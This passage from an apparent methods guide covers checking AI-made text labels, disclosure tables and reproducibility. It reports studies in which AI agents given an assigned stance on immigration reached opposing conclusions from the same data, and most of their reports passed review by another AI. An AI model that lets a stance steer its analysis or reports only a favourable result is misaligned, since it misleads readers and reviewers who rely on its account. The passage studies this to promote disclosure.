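Hand labels are the best protection against wrong conclusions about how common something is. They reveal bias whatever its cause, which supports the argument that tested performance can be enough. To compare groups, an analyst needs enough hand labels from each group, since good overall accuracy can hide the kind of mistake that made the antibiotic look safe.

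Validation fails to catch an error when the test has the same flaw as the model. New X-rays from the same sources had the same telltale lettering, and a biography would confirm that Sheryl Crow is an entertainer even though the text did not mention it. Luna's written reasoning exposed the second problem because it stated her profession. Hand labels would also have exposed it if the labellers had relied strictly on the text, but a small random sample might have contained no sparse texts about famous people.

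An analyst therefore needs to examine the model's reasons when the model will face conditions the test did not cover, or when something irrelevant might predict the answer in all the team's data. The analyst then has to test any suspected cause, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. This matters even when the overall error rate is low if people act on individual results, as doctors do, because correcting an average does not show which diagnosis is wrong.

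A researcher may try twenty prompts and report only the one that gave the most striking result. Readers can find this out only from a record of everything the researcher tried, not from hand labels or explanations.

### What to disclose

A report of a finding made with AI should give readers enough information to check it and to judge how much it depends on the choices behind it. For the email example, with some invented details, the disclosure might look like this:

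| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the model had to identify | Complaints about late delivery, under instructions that the company publishes with the report |
| The model, its version, the date and the exact prompt | Named in an appendix with the full prompt |
| Every combination tried | Three models and two prompts, which gave 26% to 33% before correction |
| How people checked the labels | People labelled a random 500 emails; the model wrongly marked 40 and missed 10 |
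| The estimate and its uncertainty | 24%, with a margin of 2.9 points; the model alone gave 30% |
| Unclear cases | Twenty of the 500 emails could reasonably count either way |
| What anyone learned about the model's reasons | Most of the 40 wrongly marked emails asked for a delivery date without complaining |

The row on unclear cases follows Nakamura and colleagues' recommendation to give a range instead of forcing every text into a category. If people had counted eight of the 20 unclear emails as complaints, the range would run from 22.4% (counting none of the 20) to 26.4% (counting all of them).

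Naming the model and prompt helps others repeat the work, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes, but a provider may withdraw a hosted model. If researchers also keep the labels, readers can still recheck the analysis.

Listing every combination tried matters more when AI carries out the whole analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents were told that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each ran 100 analyses and chose one to report.

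The two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The gap between the agents was close to zero in the first round of analyses and grew as they decided what to try next. It shrank but persisted when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

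Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed a review by another AI system. In a sample of 40 reports, there were 31 in which most human reviewers found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone could run hundreds and publish whichever result suited them best. Miao and colleagues suggest using such agents to map the range of results from reasonable analyses, and reporting how extreme the chosen result is within that range.

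A standard checklist of analysis choices would miss some that matter. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran and colleagues also had AI agents analyse the same data in different ways. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 recovered choices did not fit the list of categories, and in one example a choice outside the list changed the conclusion. Researchers who use AI agents should therefore publish the complete log of what the agents tried.
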